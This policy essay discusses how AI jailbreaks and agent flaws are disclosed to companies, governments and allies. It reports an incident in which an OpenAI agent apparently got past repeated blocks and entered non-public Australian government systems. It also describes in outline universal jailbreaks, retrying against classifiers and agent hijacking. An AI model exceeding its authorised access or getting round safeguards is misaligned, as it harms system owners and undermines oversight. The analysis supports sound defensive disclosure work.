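An AI company may also have to tell an allied government that the company's own agent has entered its systems. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines on 18 June 2026 reportedly got past repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. As far as they knew, it had not reached anyone's personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

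The agent's record of its actions was the most sensitive thing OpenAI had to share, as with the incident notices planned between Washington and Beijing. Australian officials would have needed the record to find the files the agent had left behind. OpenAI could safely give it to the people who ran the service, while other governments with similar websites would need only a general description of the weakness.

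The timing of such a notice matters more than its wording. The database does not give a date for OpenAI's notice. If the company had waited until September, the service's staff would have gone at least ten weeks without knowing what to look for, and they might have deleted some of the relevant logs. The usual 90 days is too long to wait when an intrusion has already happened, because the victim needs to inspect its machines at once.

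A company may want to delay reporting so that it can investigate first, or because the news could damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit. It can still send a short notice within a day and explain later. European rules for exploited flaws already use this staged approach, although they apply to manufacturers' own products and were not written for AI agents that break into someone else's.

### Time for defenders, dependence for allies

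The argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders need a head start. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects software to become harder to attack once makers routinely search it with AI, but warns of a dangerous period before then. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have used it to search the same programs as the maintainers.

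The value of the head start depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 that remained in November, even if no new reports arrived. A few months of restricted access therefore helps most with products that have paid developers, such as Firefox. It helps volunteers much less unless somebody picks out the worst flaws or supplies tested patches.

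The head start may also be short. On 11 May Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had built with AI. Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, but gave no comparison to support this. If he is right, restricting Mythos mostly excludes defenders, because attackers can use other models. Mozilla's experience, however, suggests that Mythos is much better than at least one earlier model.

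The restriction makes allies depend on an American company to grant them access and on the American government to let them keep it. BNP Paribas, a French bank, and Mistral, a French AI company, began developing an alternative during the dispute over access, and The Next Web expected the work to continue whatever access ENISA received. A European model would protect Europe against another order like the one in June. It would also give another group the means to find zero-days, and its owners would face the same demands for access from countries outside Europe.

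Some of the dependence could end without wider access to the models. A company could tell a few trusted national response teams about a serious flaw when it tells the software's maker, much as the American equities board can warn allied governments. Because warnings could leak, this would make sense only for flaws that an ally could act on through a workaround, such as switching off a feature.

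## Flaws in AI models themselves

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak that led Washington to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to provide information that could help in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Anthropic received the government's letter the following afternoon.

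Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it considered the results minor because other models could produce them too. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who had seen Amazon's report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

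Engineers can often settle a dispute over how serious a software flaw is by running the exploit and seeing what it lets them control. A jailbreak makes a model give answers it should refuse, so its seriousness depends on how much those answers help someone beyond what they could have found elsewhere.

### Why a jailbreak is hard to fix

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the cause of a bug and correct it. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and its maker usually can't trace a jailbreak to a few of them. The maker can instead train the model further or add a classifier, a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected such fixes to be slow and incomplete, and often to make the system work worse.

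Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier that, according to Tom's Hardware, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures could lead the company to the attacker's account. Anthropic's classifiers also block some harmless requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, reviewed the new safeguards, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

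Unlike Microsoft with Windows, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user at once, without sending out a patch that attackers could reverse-engineer. It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone can then keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

Different companies' models can share a weakness, perhaps because the companies train them on similar text and protect them in similar ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of dangerous question, though not necessarily on many models. FAR.AI, the testing organisation that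 Gleave leads, has found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer. These results show that the weakness is widespread, but not how often the same jailbreak works on different models.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in 2025 by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives a more direct comparison. When testers used one common technique, the most secure of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models answered 8 per cent.

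A discloser should test its own models before reporting a jailbreak in someone else's, or it may give the recipient a working attack on its own models. A report that explains how the finder arrived at the jailbreak can also help the recipient find others after the maker has blocked the first. IBM's DES team kept differential cryptanalysis secret for a similar reason.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

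In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does the attacker still have to do?
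- How easily could he obtain the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak rates 0. Anthropic's example is the Log4j flaw that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could, but one that let a model find it today would rate 0 because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, that jailbreak would probably have rated 0 too. That rating would favor Anthropic, which drafted the scale.

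A jailbreak gets the lowest score on the last question if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a discreet researcher's finding may then get a lower rating and a slower response than one posted online. Anthropic can raise the calculated rating, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

### What happens when an outsider reports a jailbreak

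Many AI companies have no process for receiving reports of flaws in their models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. It classed 46 companies as proactive because their policies say which AI flaws they accept reports about. Another 115 did not mention AI flaws, and 103 either rejected reports about them or had no channel.

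The policies that did discuss AI flaws were much more likely to accept some kinds than others:

| Kind of flaw | How often in scope |
|---|---|
| A breach of ordinary security, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs altered so that a model misreads them | 80% |
| Instructions hidden in material the model reads | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
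| False statements presented as fact | 17% |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary break-ins and refuse complaints about what a model says. They have some reason to, since anyone can collect examples of a chatbot being rude or wrong, and a security team could spend all its time reading them. But a policy that excludes every jailbreak also excludes one that gets a model to give instructions for a chemical weapon. The survey counts a small software company the same as OpenAI, so it measures how common the gap is, not how much danger it causes.

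Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered a definite way to report jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a reward programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which at Anthropic covers even flaws the company has fixed. The company then grades the report by rules the researcher can't see. Google suggests the feedback buttons in its products, which leave no room to explain a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

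The confidentiality agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets anyone submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure on Anthropic after the June order, and want the same terms for other dangers.

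Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally, so they have an interest in better terms, and some of their evidence comes from their own frustrations. But the programmes' published rules support much of their case. The companies' best defence is that a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so a researcher who published after the usual 90 days could release an exploit that still works. That risk justifies keeping the input secret, but not stopping a researcher from privately warning another company or a government.

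Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports consistently, tell all the affected companies at once and publish statistics. Researchers at several American universities took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, the long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. A clearinghouse would also have to decide when researchers could publish their findings. Companies fix their models at different speeds, and nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model, so a rule that required every user to be safe first might never allow publication.

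### Companies warning their competitors

The large developers have their own private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to share information about AI risks. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop biological weapons.

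Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had set up a confidential system intended to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which restricts what rival companies may tell each other. Members had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. The Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other AI developers.

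The progress report doesn't include how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many the recipients fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Yearly totals would help outsiders judge whether the channel works and would reveal very little about any one jailbreak.

Members have an incentive to share, much as the British and American navies did when they used the same convoy cipher. If someone used one member's model in a biological attack, all members would probably face new restrictions. But a company that has just found a jailbreak in its own model has a reason to wait. If it warns competitors before it has a fix, they learn how to break its model and perhaps how to embarrass it. The agreement is voluntary, so a company can leave the others exposed until it has finished its own repair.

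### Government institutes testing American models

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test companies' models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two results that show how ordinary software flaws differ from jailbreaks.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. The testers first thought an attacker couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

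UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and UK AISI tested them again. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

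OpenAI and Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a great deal of secret information. OpenAI provided unreleased safeguards and versions of its models without some of their restrictions, and stopped its systems from banning the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including internal documents and the scores its classifiers gave to each attempt. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak. A thief who broke into either institute might find descriptions of a company's whole defence, which would be more useful than a single jailbreak.

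The public learned much less. Both companies described the kinds of flaw the institutes had found and their own responses, but didn't publish inputs an attacker could reuse. OpenAI gave a success rate and a repair time for the agent flaws, while Anthropic gave neither for its jailbreaks. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the companies' posts for details. This approach protects the safeguards but lets each company choose how to describe its own failures.

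### What national institutes could tell each other

Britain and the United States also belong to an international network of AI institutes, and most of its members have no leading AI company at home. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two questions for deciding what to tell the network. Is the information sensitive or commercially secret? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or endanger national security? The answers put it in one of three classes:

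| Class | Answers | Examples | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident | The whole network |
| "Gray Area" | Unclear on one or both | Detailed testing methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Yes to either | Test results before release, reports of break-ins at AI companies, model weights | Perhaps a trusted ally |

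Published activity roughly follows this pattern. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the network had met in Seoul to discuss good practice in testing. Britain and the United States, meanwhile, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Thurnherr's scheme sorts information but doesn't specify who should act on it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a system for the United States in which a "finder", such as a company or independent researcher, reports a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator". The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger before the public hears of it. Gold Eagle now does something similar for software flaws.

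Their proposal covers what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak is a way to make the model do it. This difference helps protect the finding, because a health agency can prepare for a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen without knowing which input produces the advice.

Suppose UK AISI finds a jailbreak that makes Heron, a fictional American model, give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The jailbreak also works, less reliably, on a Chinese open-weight model. Heron's maker needs two weeks to block it. Japan's government uses Heron, and Japanese companies have their own models.

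Under Thurnherr's test, the input is High Trust information because a leak would endanger security. The standard the testers used to judge the answers is a No Brainer, and Britain can share it with the whole network. The fact that Heron failed is probably High Trust until the repair and falls in the Gray Area afterwards. Under O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, the coordinator would also tell defenders outside the AI industry, such as companies that make DNA to order, which could check suspicious orders more carefully.

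Britain might combine the two schemes like this:

| Recipient | Before Heron's repair | After Heron's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker | The input, the answers and how the testers found it | The results of a new test |
| Japan's institute | The type of danger and which uses to suspend | The input, if Japan can protect it, to test Japanese models |
| The Chinese developer | Nothing | The type of danger and how often its model failed |

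Britain would wait before telling the Chinese developer because a full report could give Beijing two weeks to use the jailbreak against Heron. The delay does less harm than it would with ordinary software because people already have copies of the Chinese model, and the developer can protect only its own service and later versions.

The developer might not believe a report that leaves out the input. Britain could ask the developer to choose some harmless questions that its model should refuse. Britain could then run the jailbreak with those questions on a copy of the model in London and send back the answers. The developer wouldn't see the input, though it might suspect that the British had written the answers themselves. Britain couldn't hide the input this way if the model ran only on the developer's servers, because the developer could read it in the server records.

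### Publishing the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models

The US government was less discreet about DeepSeek. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Besides the jailbreak results, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

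CAISI's findings on DeepSeek gave attackers little that they didn't already have. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers used public jailbreak prompts and ran the models from local weights. CAISI had no spy or interception to protect, and DeepSeek couldn't watch the tests. CAISI did use some private tests, built with universities and other agencies. Keeping those tests secret makes sense because a developer that had them could train its next model to pass them without making it any safer.

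Much of the criticism concerned the politics of the report. President Trump's AI plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data.

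Hartford's point is a fair reply to the government's tone, but it doesn't contradict the measurements, because an agent can be easy to hijack even if nobody built in a back door. The jailbreak comparison has a different limitation. When NIST later evaluated GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it acknowledged that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. The 94 per cent figure is therefore little guide to what a determined criminal could do with DeepSeek's weights. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary users, because a hijacked agent harms the person who trusted it.

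This warning is easier to check than most warnings about a rival, because a reader who distrusts Washington can download the same models and try public jailbreaks on them. The private tests are harder to check. CAISI may have gained some credibility by reporting that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

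### A recognition model that allies share

Allies have begun to share military AI. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sources to help commanders follow a battle and select targets. A flaw in such a system could mislead several countries' forces at once.

Official policy covers testing AI models more clearly than warning allies about their flaws. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for members to test the security and robustness of AI applications throughout their use and to protect them from interference. The strategy's 2024 revision calls for an alliance-wide system of AI testing. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Neither the public summaries of NATO's strategy nor the directive explains how one ally should warn another about a flaw in a model.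 Armed forces would normally classify such warnings, so public documents are a poor guide to how often allies exchange them.

Suppose several NATO members use a model that identifies vehicles in drone images, and one member discovers that a certain kind of camouflage makes it mistake rocket launchers for lorries. CSET's research suggests that the flaw could be present in some copies and absent from others, because each country may have trained its copy further on its own images. It also suggests that the discoverer needs to warn the people using the model as well as its maker, because repairs are slow and incomplete.

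The users can act on a general instruction, such as having a person check every lorry near the front. But each country also needs to know whether its own copy of the model has the flaw, and the clearest way to test for it is with photographs of the camouflage. An enemy who obtained the photographs could reproduce the camouflage. A laboratory run by the alliance could keep the photographs, test each country's model and report only how often it failed. Members would have to trust the laboratory with their models, much as they had to trust SECAN with details of their ciphers.

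If the discoverer learned of the flaw from an intercepted message, it can protect that source by reproducing the mistake with its own photographs. The enemy may still become suspicious if allied drones suddenly start recognising the launchers. The allies could make the change less noticeable by including the fix in a regular update, since the enemy would expect occasional improvements.
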